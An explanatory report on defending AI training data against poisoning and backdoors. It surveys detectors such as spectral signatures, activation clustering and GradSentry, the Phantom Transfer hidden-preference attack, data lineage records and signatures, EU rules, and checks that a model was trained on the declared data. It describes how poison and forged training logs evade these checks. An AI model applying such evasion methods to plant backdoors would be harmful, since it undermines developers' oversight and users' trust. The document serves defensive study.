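Clean-label poison can defeat the method at much higher rates. If image 6 had the same features as image 5, the two would always get the same score. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes correctly labelled poison whose features are nearly the same as those of other images. In its tests, the detector was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and could flag 135. It found none of them for most pairs of classes, and about half for one pair. Picking 135 images at random would have caught 15 or more on average, so for most pairs the score did worse than chance.

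### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses much the same insight but looks for a separate group instead of outliers. The auditor trains a model on the untrusted data and takes each example's features from the last hidden layer. For each class, the auditor compresses these features to a few numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which puts each example in the group whose average is nearest. If the groups look distinct enough, the auditor treats one as poison.

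K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* points out. In the bird example, it could separate image 6 from the others. If someone then deleted image 6 and ran k-means again, it would split the five clean birds into two groups.

The auditor therefore needs a measure of how distinct the groups are. A common choice is the silhouette score. Each example's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. A high average score suggests poison. However, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores of clean and poisoned sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than poisoned ones.

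### Tests on data for language models

Those early methods need classes, which a set of questions and written answers doesn't have. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by its gradient, the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. They use only the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and compute its 16 largest singular values. These measure how much of the change lies in each of 16 independent directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and the score is their normalised entropy:

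*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher, because they teach the model both how to answer the question and how to react to the trigger. The program looks for a dip between the low and high scores and removes every example that scores above it. If there is no clear dip, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

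In tests of four attacks on four sets of 3,401 to 5,000 questions, GradSentry found every poisoned example, whether poison made up 1% or 90% of the data. The table shows how much data GradSentry and two methods based on clustering each wrongly removed when run on clean data.

| Clean dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.64% | 47.54% | 20.55% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06% | 4.30% | 33.84% |
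| CoQA | 0.06% | 22.36% | 43.24% |
| NQ | 0.58% | 8.34% | 8.84% |

All four attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, which is conspicuous behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack to evade GradSentry by surrounding the poison with more ordinary text, and GradSentry still caught all the poison. But they required this attacker to keep the same trigger and link. An attacker who could choose a subtler behaviour might escape detection.

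In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this subtler kind of poison. Their training sets contained short, ordinary-looking answers that gave a model a hidden preference for something, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They tried 11 defences, including a count of unusually frequent words and an AI judge that read each example. These two caught every poisoned example in an older kind of backdoor attack, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6.0% respectively.

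Neither method flagged more than 5.8% of the new poisoned examples, even when the researchers gave the judge a full description of the attack. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they could hardly distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the data left after each defence. The table shows how often the model named the attacker's choice when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country.

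| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| AI judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on this poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

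Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method needs a clean majority to compare the poison against, and every example in these datasets was poisoned. This doesn't explain the poor results of the AI judge, which could assess each answer separately.

This attack also depends on the poisoned share of the data. In an experiment with another model, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack is therefore more plausible from a company that supplies a whole fine-tuning set than from someone who plants comments on the web.

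*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar trouble with inconspicuous poison. It tested an AI judge of quality and three programs that look for unusual text. In most configurations, these detectors found no poisoned examples, because the poison read like ordinary, on-topic answers.

### False alarms in a large corpus

Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are poisoned, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A detector finds all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents. That is still about 100,000 clean documents, so only one flag in 400 is right. In general, if *p* is the poisoned share of documents, *d* the share of poison detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

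share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same detector would do well on a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples with 250 poisoned, where it would wrongly flag about five.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the developer uses the flags. One person reading a document a minute could read all the flagged ones in about ten months of full-time work, which a large company can afford. Deleting them all unread would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. But the developer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether anyone had attacked the corpus. A clean corpus would also produce about 100,000 flags, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 300, more than the 250 that the poison adds.

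Few detectors have a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. At GradSentry's average of 2.8% across the four clean datasets, the developer would lose 2.8 million documents. The rate may be higher still on web corpora, which mix many sources. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, removed 5–10% of clean single-source datasets but 20% of a mixture.

Speed is less of an obstacle. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so 100 million examples would take one GPU 23 to 58 days. Web documents are usually longer than the questions in these tests, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the method on pretraining data.

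### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence methods start from a known bad output and ask which training examples caused it. A simple version multiplies two gradients, one for the bad output and one for a training example:

influence = gradient of the output · gradient of the example

If the bad output has the gradient (2, 1), an example with the gradient (3, 0) scores 6, and one with (−1, 2) scores 0. A high score means that training on the example made the bad output more likely. The auditor ranks every example by score and reads the top of the list. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a more exact version of this method, to neural networks.

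These scores can fail when poisoned and clean examples are very similar. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Methods based on gradients alone did poorly because of this similarity. The paper's own method, RepT, also uses the model's internal representations, and nearly all the examples it ranked as poisoned were poisoned.

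However, RepT needs a prompt that sets off the backdoor, and the auditor may never find one. Tran and colleagues raised the same concern about influence functions, since a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary tests. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences. An AI judge found something wrong in every test of a model whose hidden preference needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The judge did substantially worse on models whose preference appeared only after a trigger.

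Influence methods are most useful after an incident. Once an auditor has traced a bad answer to a few documents, they can look for others from the same source, including ones that no detector flagged.

### Treating comments and their sources differently

Developers could delete comments or give less weight to pages that let anyone post. Graf and colleagues also propose applying separate filters to comments, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier.

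Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these. By their counts, only about 0.8% of crawled pages have comments and accept them from people without an account, so the rule for open pages would probably affect few pages. An attacker could respond by creating accounts, which takes more work. Comparing crawls would flag every busy discussion and miss comments already there at the first crawl. It might work better on old pages that suddenly attract new comments.

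Separate filters for comments seem the most promising of these ideas because they would judge a comment apart from the article above it, though well-written lies could still pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching forums for the addresses of poisoning services. All three services they found in Common Crawl had appeared on Reddit, but this defence is also untested.

### Rewriting the corpus

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph.

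| Planted text | Pages | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | 6.7% kept the trigger, 70.0% the answer |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes odd strings of characters but keeps meaning, so it should work well against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. About three of 250 poisoned documents would still be poisoned after rewriting, and 100 were too few to plant the backdoor in that experiment. An attacker who knew about the rewriting would need to get about 21,000 poisoned documents into the corpus for 250 to survive it. These figures are rough because the two teams used different kinds of gibberish and Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten pages.

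About two thirds of the planted claims survived. Draganov and colleagues trained models on rewritten data, and the models still picked up the hidden preferences. Rewriting weakened three of the four preferences in GPT-4.1 Mini, but the model named the United Kingdom more often than it did when examples were removed at random.

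## Tracking data from its source to the training run

A signed root hash covers the exact records that a maintainer put into the tree, but developers rarely train on them unchanged. They first discard unsuitable documents, remove duplicates and convert the remaining text into numeric tokens. Removing even one document changes the root hash, and converting the text changes the hash of every record, so the developer can't check the final training files against the maintainer's signature.

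Hashing the finished files doesn't show how they were produced from the signed corpus. Developers can document this with lineage records, which list every step between the source and the training run, with hashes of the data before and after each step.

### What a lineage record contains

Here is an invented record for one step, a filter that removes short documents and pages from blocked websites. Real hashes are longer.

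| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Raw text, root hash b27c |
| Program | Filter code, version 8d04 |
| Settings | Minimum length 50 words; block list with hash 5e91 |
| Operator | The data team's account on server 12 |
| Output | Filtered text, root hash 90de |
| Signature | Made with the server's key over all the fields above |

The record includes the block list's hash because a different list would produce a different output from the same text. If the filter also picked documents at random, the record would need the random number generator's seed. With this information, an auditor can rerun the step and compare the result with 90de.

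Some processing steps can give different results when rerun. A model that scores documents for quality can give slightly different scores on different hardware, so a document near the cut-off might pass on one machine and fail on another. The differences are usually larger when a language model rewrites the text. The developer has to keep the output of these steps, because rerunning them may not reproduce it.

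The records form a graph that connects each dataset to the ones it came from. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides common terms for such graphs. A dataset is an "entity", the filtering is an "activity" and the operator is an "agent". Links such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" connect them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the shared terms let different tools exchange records. The terms alone offer no protection, since anyone can write a false record in the right format.

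### A change between two steps

Suppose a developer prepares a corpus in four steps and keeps a signed record of each. After the second step, someone with access to the storage adds 250 poisoned documents to the filtered text without recording the change.

| Step | Input | Output | Input after the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect pages | 3f1a | b27c | 3f1a | b27c |
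| 2. Filter | b27c | 90de | b27c | **90de** |
| 3. Remove duplicates | 90de | 41f8 | **7ab3** | e09d |
| 4. Convert to tokens | 41f8 | c655 | e09d | 18f4 |

All four signatures are still valid after the edit, because each program correctly recorded what it read and wrote. The final hash, 18f4, also matches the files the model will train on. The tampering becomes visible only when someone compares the records. The filter's output, 90de, matches no later input, and the third step read 7ab3, which no earlier step produced.

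An unused output isn't suspicious by itself, since developers often prepare a version of a dataset and then abandon it. An input with no recorded source always needs an explanation, although the explanation may be innocent. For example, an engineer might have repaired a broken file by hand and forgotten to record the change.

To find the added documents, the developer needs the record hashes from before and after the edit. Comparing two Merkle trees from the top down works well for a flipped label, but the inserted documents shift every later document, so most branches differ. The developer can more simply sort both lists of hashes and look for the 250 that appear in only one.

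The attacker could fill the gap with a fifth signed record describing a "manual correction" that turned 90de into 7ab3. The chain would then be complete, so the developer also needs rules about who may perform which steps. An attacker who controlled the third program could have it read 7ab3 but record 90de. The root hashes would then match, but an auditor who reran the step on the genuine filtered text would get 41f8 instead of e09d.

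If a step only removes documents, every record hash in its output should also be in its input. The auditor can compare the two lists, which takes less computation than running the program again. This would expose all 250 added documents even if the third step's record were false, as long as the filter's list was genuine. It can't show whether a filter wrongly removed good documents. It also doesn't work for the conversion to tokens, which changes every record. That step gives the same result each time, so the auditor can repeat it to check the output.

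### Tools for keeping records

Many developers already keep some of these records so that they can repeat their experiments. Git works well for code but poorly for large data files, so DVC (Data Version Control) stores the data elsewhere and puts small files containing its hashes into Git. One Git version then identifies both the code and the data. MLflow, another free program, records the settings and results of each training run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes using DVC and MLflow together as common practice and says the combination provides "full lineage".

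Git and DVC may record enough to repeat last month's experiment, but not enough for security. Unsigned Git commits can list a false author, and DVC has traditionally identified files by their MD5 hashes, which don't protect against a dishonest supplier.

The in-toto framework was designed with attackers in mind. It comes from software security, where code also passes through several programs before anyone uses it. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a statement, called an attestation, that records the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. A program checks the attestations against the plan. In the four-step example, this check could reject both the unexplained input and the attacker's "manual correction".

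SLSA, a related standard, grades how far such a record can be trusted. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted service creates and signs it, rather than the developer's own computer. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key away from the programs it runs. A compromised duplicate remover could still produce a bad output, but it couldn't forge the service's signature on a false record. The levels were written for building software, so a developer has to decide what they mean for a dataset. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists the contents of an SLSA record as the product, the builder, the instructions, the settings and the dependencies, which are close to the fields a data filter's record needs.

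Developers can also link the records by including in each one the hashes of the records before it. The hash of the last record then depends on the whole history, much as a Merkle root depends on every leaf. A developer who publishes that hash before training can't later rewrite a step undetected. But the records with the gap between 90de and 7ab3 would also produce a valid final hash, so somebody still has to compare each step's inputs with the outputs of earlier steps.

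A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of the datasets, models and software in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with software and now cover AI. An inventory can help show whether a model used a certain dataset, but it is usually less useful for finding out what happened to the dataset along the way. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* mentions a program, kBs-aibom, that builds inventories from running systems and labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. These labels help an investigator distinguish a supplier's unsupported statement from an observed fact.

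Publishers can supply part of the inventory. Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, fields and licence, and can include file hashes. It describes the dataset as published, so each developer still has to record their own filtering.

There is little evidence on how well tools for monitoring, auditing and record-keeping in AI systems work in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such tools. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions.

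### VAMP

The signed manifests that Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2021 were part of VAMP, an early lineage system. The researchers adapted VAMP from AMP, a system for tracing pictures and videos back to their publishers. The BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the New York Times were using AMP in a joint project against faked media.

When someone makes a new dataset or model from an old one, VAMP gives the new one a manifest that points to the manifests of its sources. A fine-tuned model points to the model it started from, and an unpacked dataset points to the compressed file. A user can follow these pointers from a finished model back to the original data. VAMP also records manifests in a public ledger, which preserves the order of publication even if a publisher's clock is wrong.

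The pointers in the manifests lead only backwards, so finding every model that used a bad dataset requires searching all the later manifests. That search will miss any developer who never uploaded one. The main fields that Stokes and colleagues list also leave out the settings of the program that changed the data, so an auditor could learn that one dataset came from another but might not be able to repeat the step.

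A larger limitation is that Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's service, its software tools and its computers' operating systems are secure. They justify this by saying that VAMP was built with security as its main concern. The assumption is fair for a well-run central service, but it doesn't cover an insider who controls the computer where the records are made. Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but don't report any attempt to tamper with a dataset it protects.

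Atlas, a later system that Gan and Ghodsi describe, addresses part of this problem. It runs its record-making program inside a protected area of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't easily alter the records.

### Blocking data with poor records

Lineage records protect a model only if somebody checks them before training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every dataset, model and software package would have to pass before a developer used it for training or released it to users.

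Suppliers would provide two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data versions, code, software environment, settings, hardware and timing of a training run. Suppliers write these as in-toto attestations, sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the hash of the finished file, so nobody can attach them to a different file. Release claims cover the file format, any code inside the file, the results of malware scans and the permissions the file needs. Suppliers provide these as a CycloneDX bill of materials.

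The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows the item, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review. In one example from the paper, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the model tries to contact an unknown server when the team opens it in an isolated environment, the gate may block it.

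Few publishers sign their work, so a gate that blocked all unsigned data would block almost everything. Quarantine therefore makes sense, but quarantining all of that data would give reviewers more work than they could do carefully, and they might start approving items by habit.

Tan and colleagues have not tested the gate. They plan to measure its speed, its false alarms and the share of steps in simulated attacks that trigger at least one rule. That share will mean little without the false-alarm rate, since a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%.

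The gate would also let through a poisoned dataset with a valid signature, accurate claims and a safe file format. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't fully detect backdoors. Their training claims include the settings and random seeds only as hashes. This keeps the values private, but an auditor can't repeat a training run from hashes.

### Measuring how much two datasets overlap

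Two datasets that differ in a single record have root hashes as different as those of two datasets with nothing in common. An investigator may need to know how much they share. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a program that the security company released in May 2025, estimates this from short fingerprints, without access to either dataset. It uses a method called MinHash:

1. Hash every record in the dataset.
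2. Put those hashes into 400 different random orders, using the same orders for every dataset.
3. Save the hash that comes first in each order. These 400 hashes are the fingerprint.
4. To compare two datasets, count how many of the 400 positions match.

To see why this works, imagine putting all the records from both datasets into one random order. Each distinct record is equally likely to come first. The two fingerprints match at that position only if the first record is in both datasets. For datasets *A* and *B*, the chance of a match is therefore:

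number of records in both *A* and *B* / number of distinct records in *A* or *B*

Trail of Bits tested Datasig on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Datasig estimated a 52.5% overlap between the training set and half of it, where the true overlap is 50%. It estimated a 13% overlap between the test set and the full dataset, where the true overlap is 14.3% (10,000 of 70,000 images). These errors are in line with the company's stated margin of about 5%. In theory, 400 positions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points when the overlap is 50%.

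That margin is fine for telling whether two models learned from largely the same data, but not for detecting a small amount of poison. If an attacker replaces 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus, each position in the fingerprint has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing. All 400 positions would therefore stay the same 99.8% of the time, while the root hash would always change.

Datasig could also miss a known set of poisoned documents inside a larger dataset. If someone mixed 250 of them into a million clean ones, the fingerprints of the poisoned set and the mixture would have no matches about 90% of the time. Datasig counts only identical records as shared, so a set of pictures and a copy with every picture resized would appear to have nothing in common.

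Trail of Bits suggests using fingerprints from its Datasig tool to detect that a model may have trained on compromised data. This works only if the developer fingerprinted the data the model actually used, because Datasig examines the dataset, not the model.

### Tracing a poisoned source after an incident

Suppose users report that a chatbot recommends a malicious program, and an investigator traces the bad answers to a few training documents. The lineage records show that these documents all came from one website. The investigator then searches the records in the other direction, from the site to everything made from its pages. In this example, the site supplied 400 poisoned documents.

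| Item | Made from | Poisoned documents included |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl A | Web pages | 400 |
| Corpus B | Crawl A, lightly filtered | 300 |
| Corpus C | Crawl A, strictly filtered | 0 |
| Model D | Corpus B | 300 |
| Model E | Corpus C | 0 |
| Dataset F | Answers written by model D | 0 |
| Model G | Model E, fine-tuned on dataset F | 0 |

If the records cover only whole datasets, the investigator has to suspect everything in the table, because it all goes back to crawl A. If each document has kept a label naming its source, the investigator can clear corpus C and model E. Keeping these labels is easy during filtering but takes more care during the conversion to tokens, when developers often join several documents into one training example.

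Dataset F and model G are harder to judge. They contain nothing from the website, but dataset F was generated by a model that had learned from the website. Draganov and colleagues found that ordinary-looking answers can pass on a hidden preference, so searching dataset F for the site's text wouldn't show that it's safe. Lineage records therefore need to list models as sources of data, especially as developers train on more AI-written text.

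The developer should repair corpus B by rebuilding it from crawl A without the bad website. Deleting the 300 documents from the finished corpus could leave it without some genuine articles, because the duplicate remover may have kept the bad site's copies and discarded the originals.

Developers may have to retrain Model D from the beginning. Restarting from a copy saved during training would save time, but the copy must date from before the model was trained on any poisoned documents. If 300 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first will appear on average only 0.3% of the way through, so almost every saved copy would have been made after that point.

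Model G takes much less work to fix, because the developer can return to model E and repeat the fine-tuning without dataset F. In general, poison that enters at a late stage takes less work to remove, provided the developer kept a copy of the model from before that stage.

Retraining model D might not be necessary if the planted behaviour has faded. The developer can test for it because the bad answers are known in this case. A clean result would be reassuring only about that behaviour, since others may have been planted through the same website. That risk may be acceptable for a small research model, but probably not for an agent that can run commands on customers' computers.

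The decision is simpler when a check fails before training. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, tells developers to stop the run and audit the whole database for changes. It also suggests that a sudden, large drop in performance is more likely to come from an attack, while a slow decline is more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data a model receives in use. That rule wouldn't help with backdoors, which barely affect ordinary performance.

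### False, missing and incomplete records

A lineage record begins when somebody collects the data, so it depends on what that person knows and is willing to admit. A company might sign a statement that doctors wrote its medical answers when in fact a chatbot did. The signature would help in a later dispute, but it wouldn't prove the claim.

An accurate lineage record may not reveal poisoning. If an attacker inserts a false passage into Wikipedia just before a snapshot, the record will correctly list Wikipedia as the source. The developer can later use the record to remove the passage, but has no reason to do so until somebody notices the error.

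Text from web crawls has the least detailed records. A crawler can save a page's address, its hash and the time of the visit, but it usually can't identify who wrote a comment on the page. If a website takes part in Poison Fountain, the record for its page would include the site but not the poisoning service.

Published datasets often have poor records too. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. Licences are among the easier details to record, so records of who labelled the data and which filters it passed through may well be worse, though the licence figures don't measure this.

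*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that AI models can help fill in missing records but may make things up. An invented entry is worse for security than an empty one, because an investigator will follow up a gap but may accept a plausible entry.

A record may also leave out something that affected the result. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) compares this to a problem with programs that build software, which save time by skipping any step whose recorded inputs haven't changed. This works only if the list of inputs is complete, and the paper notes that such lists are often wrong.

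The same mistake in a data filter could give an attacker an opening. Suppose the filter downloads the latest block list from the internet each time it runs, and the record doesn't mention the list. Anyone who can edit the list can let a blocked website back in, while the code, settings and raw text all still match their recorded hashes. Rerunning the filter later might give a different output, but that wouldn't prove tampering, because an honest update to the list could also change the output.

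Finally, a step can do the wrong thing and still be recorded accurately. An insider might change the filter's code so that it accepts any document containing a certain phrase. The record would list the altered version of the code, the hashes would match, and a rerun would produce the same poisoned output. Someone has to review the code or inspect the data to discover the change. Investigators can then use the records to find every dataset that the altered version processed.

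### What governments ask of developers

*AI Data Security* is voluntary guidance from agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, including the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Much of it describes lineage records. It recommends a signed database to which people can only add entries. The original data should carry a signature, and anyone who changes it should sign the new version. If a developer permanently crops or resizes a picture, the result should become a new entry with a note of the change. The developer should verify the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database.

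The NSA and its partners concede that developers may sometimes need to delete old material, which an append-only database doesn't allow. To make deletion possible, a developer can keep the signed hashes and records permanently but store the data itself separately.

The agencies acknowledge that web-crawled data has no original, checked version to hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example using a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would defeat someone who bought a single expired domain. It would work less well against a group like the Pravda network, which publishes the same material on many sites, and it would discard genuine pictures that appear only once. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist.

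The EU's AI Act makes some of this law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to have suitable practices for handling training data, including its origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documents to describe, where relevant, where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it.

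Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning, and its fifth paragraph requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Neither Article 15 nor Article 10 requires hashes, signatures or a record of every step. A developer could probably satisfy Article 10 with a careful written description that nobody could check against the files. Article 15 may require developers to show that the data hasn't been tampered with, which would be much easier with signed records.

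In July 2026, the European Union postponed these rules in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that releases a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting either article, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

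## Proving which data a model was trained on

Signed root hashes and lineage records describe the data a developer prepared, but don't show that the developer trained on it. A company could publish the root hash of a clean corpus and then train on a different one, or mix 250 extra documents in with the declared ones. Every hash would still match, because nobody has altered the clean corpus. Xu and colleagues accept this gap and don't use their ledger to prove the steps between the starting model and the finished one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the related possibility that a developer trains on privately scraped data first and on the approved dataset afterwards.

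Each training step updates the model's parameters using one batch of records. To check the whole run, a verifier needs the records covered by a published root hash, the order in which the trainer used them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier also needs a way to confirm that training on the stated batches leads from each checkpoint to the next. The trainer has to commit to the records, their order and the checkpoints before learning which parts the verifier will check.

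### Why repeated training doesn't match exactly

The simplest check is to repeat the whole training run, but this takes as much computation as the original. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

Even an honest repetition of a training run usually gives slightly different parameters, because computers round the result of each addition. Suppose a processor keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. If it adds 1000 and 0.4 first, it gets 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, and Su and colleagues explain that different GPUs may add the pieces in a different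 order. The next training step then starts from slightly different parameters, so the differences can grow.

A verifier therefore has to accept a near match, so some tampering can go undetected. In *SciCheck*, a system for checking training in scientific research, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest repetitions. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance that the parameters had moved.

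### Checking a random sample of steps

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposed a check based on a hash tree. The tree covers the training settings, the hashes of the data, the checkpoints and the list of records used between each pair of checkpoints. The trainer signs the root. The verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints at random, confirms that their details belong to the tree, and repeats that training.

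The formula is the same as for relabelling a random sample. If a share *f* of the steps is false and the verifier repeats *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

In a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, the trainer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents. The verifier repeats 1,000 of the steps, or 1%.

| How the poison is spread | False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
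|---|---|---|
| 1 document in each of 250 steps | 250 | 91.8% |
| 5 documents in each of 50 steps | 50 | 39.4% |
| 50 documents in each of 5 steps | 5 | 4.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching the attack in the last row, the verifier would have to repeat about 45,000 steps, nearly half the run. However, Souly and colleagues found that concentrating the poison by putting more of it in each batch increased the total number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

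The formula also assumes that a false step always fails when the verifier repeats it. Choi and colleagues used batches of 491,520 tokens. One extra document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, would be 0.3% of such a batch. Its effect on the parameters could be smaller than the tolerance for rounding errors, and then even repeating every step wouldn't reveal it.

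If the declared dataset contains the poisoned documents, none of the steps is false, so the run passes. Berghoff says this and recommends separate methods for finding bad data.

In Berghoff's example, the attacker falsifies five of 2,500 stretches of training and the verifier checks 50, so the attacker escapes detection about 90% of the time. The trainer can also lie about how many steps a stretch contains, hiding a large amount of poisoned training in a stretch that looks ordinary. The verifier can't discover this without repeating that stretch. Berghoff suggests checking stretches with unusually large changes more often, but notes that an attacker could spread the change over neighbouring checkpoints. The paper reports no experiments.

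Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on models with up to 500,000 parameters. Their verifier repeated 10 segments of 50 steps from each run. When a trainer had skipped the last 10% of the training and invented the records for it, the formula predicted that at most 35% of runs would pass. The actual share was 31% to 49%, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, nearly all the passes happened because the verifier drew no false segments. In one case, it drew a partly false segment, but the tolerance was too loose to reject it.

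By the same formula, repeating 29 segments would catch 95% of these runs. But if a trainer altered only one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor, repeating 10 segments would catch it just 1.5–12% of the time. The whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trained a reference model. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

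Nguyen and colleagues also point out two gaps in their design. If the verifier announces the chosen segments during training, a trainer who has seen all 10 knows that nobody will check the rest. A trainer could also submit genuine segments from one run with the finished model from another, unless the verifier confirms that each segment starts where the previous one ended. The verifier can confirm this using only the checkpoint hashes.

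### Proof-of-learning

In 2021, Jia and others proposed proof-of-learning, which also relies on checkpoints and repeated steps. It was meant to let a model's owner prove they had trained it if someone stole a copy. The owner logs the checkpoints, the records used between them and signatures of the data. To save time, the verifier repeats only the steps that produced the largest changes in each pass through the data, since forged logs should contain large jumps.

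*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forgers could produce logs that passed verification using a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. One weakness was the tolerance for rounding errors, since nobody had a precise model of how much honest runs should differ. Another was the rule for choosing which steps the verifier repeats, because a forger who knows it can influence the choice. Choosing steps at random after the trainer commits to the log fixes the selection problem but not the tolerance problem. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works. Their examples include an image classifier with 270,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

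Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to detecting poisoning. It counts a forgery as successful only if the forgery takes less computing power than honest training, but someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The verifier should reject a false account of the data even if the trainer used as much computing power as is feasible to produce it. They describe their methods as a first attempt that doesn't provably reach this goal.

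Their first method fixes the order of the data. The trainer has to derive the random seed from the dataset itself, where *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the records and *r* is a number the trainer chooses:

seed = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₙ*) ‖ *r*)

The seed is derived from the training data and determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the records. Changing one bit of one record therefore produces a completely different order, so a trainer with a poisoned model can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the checkpoints. Otherwise, the trainer could search for an arrangement of clean data that seemed to lead to the same parameters.

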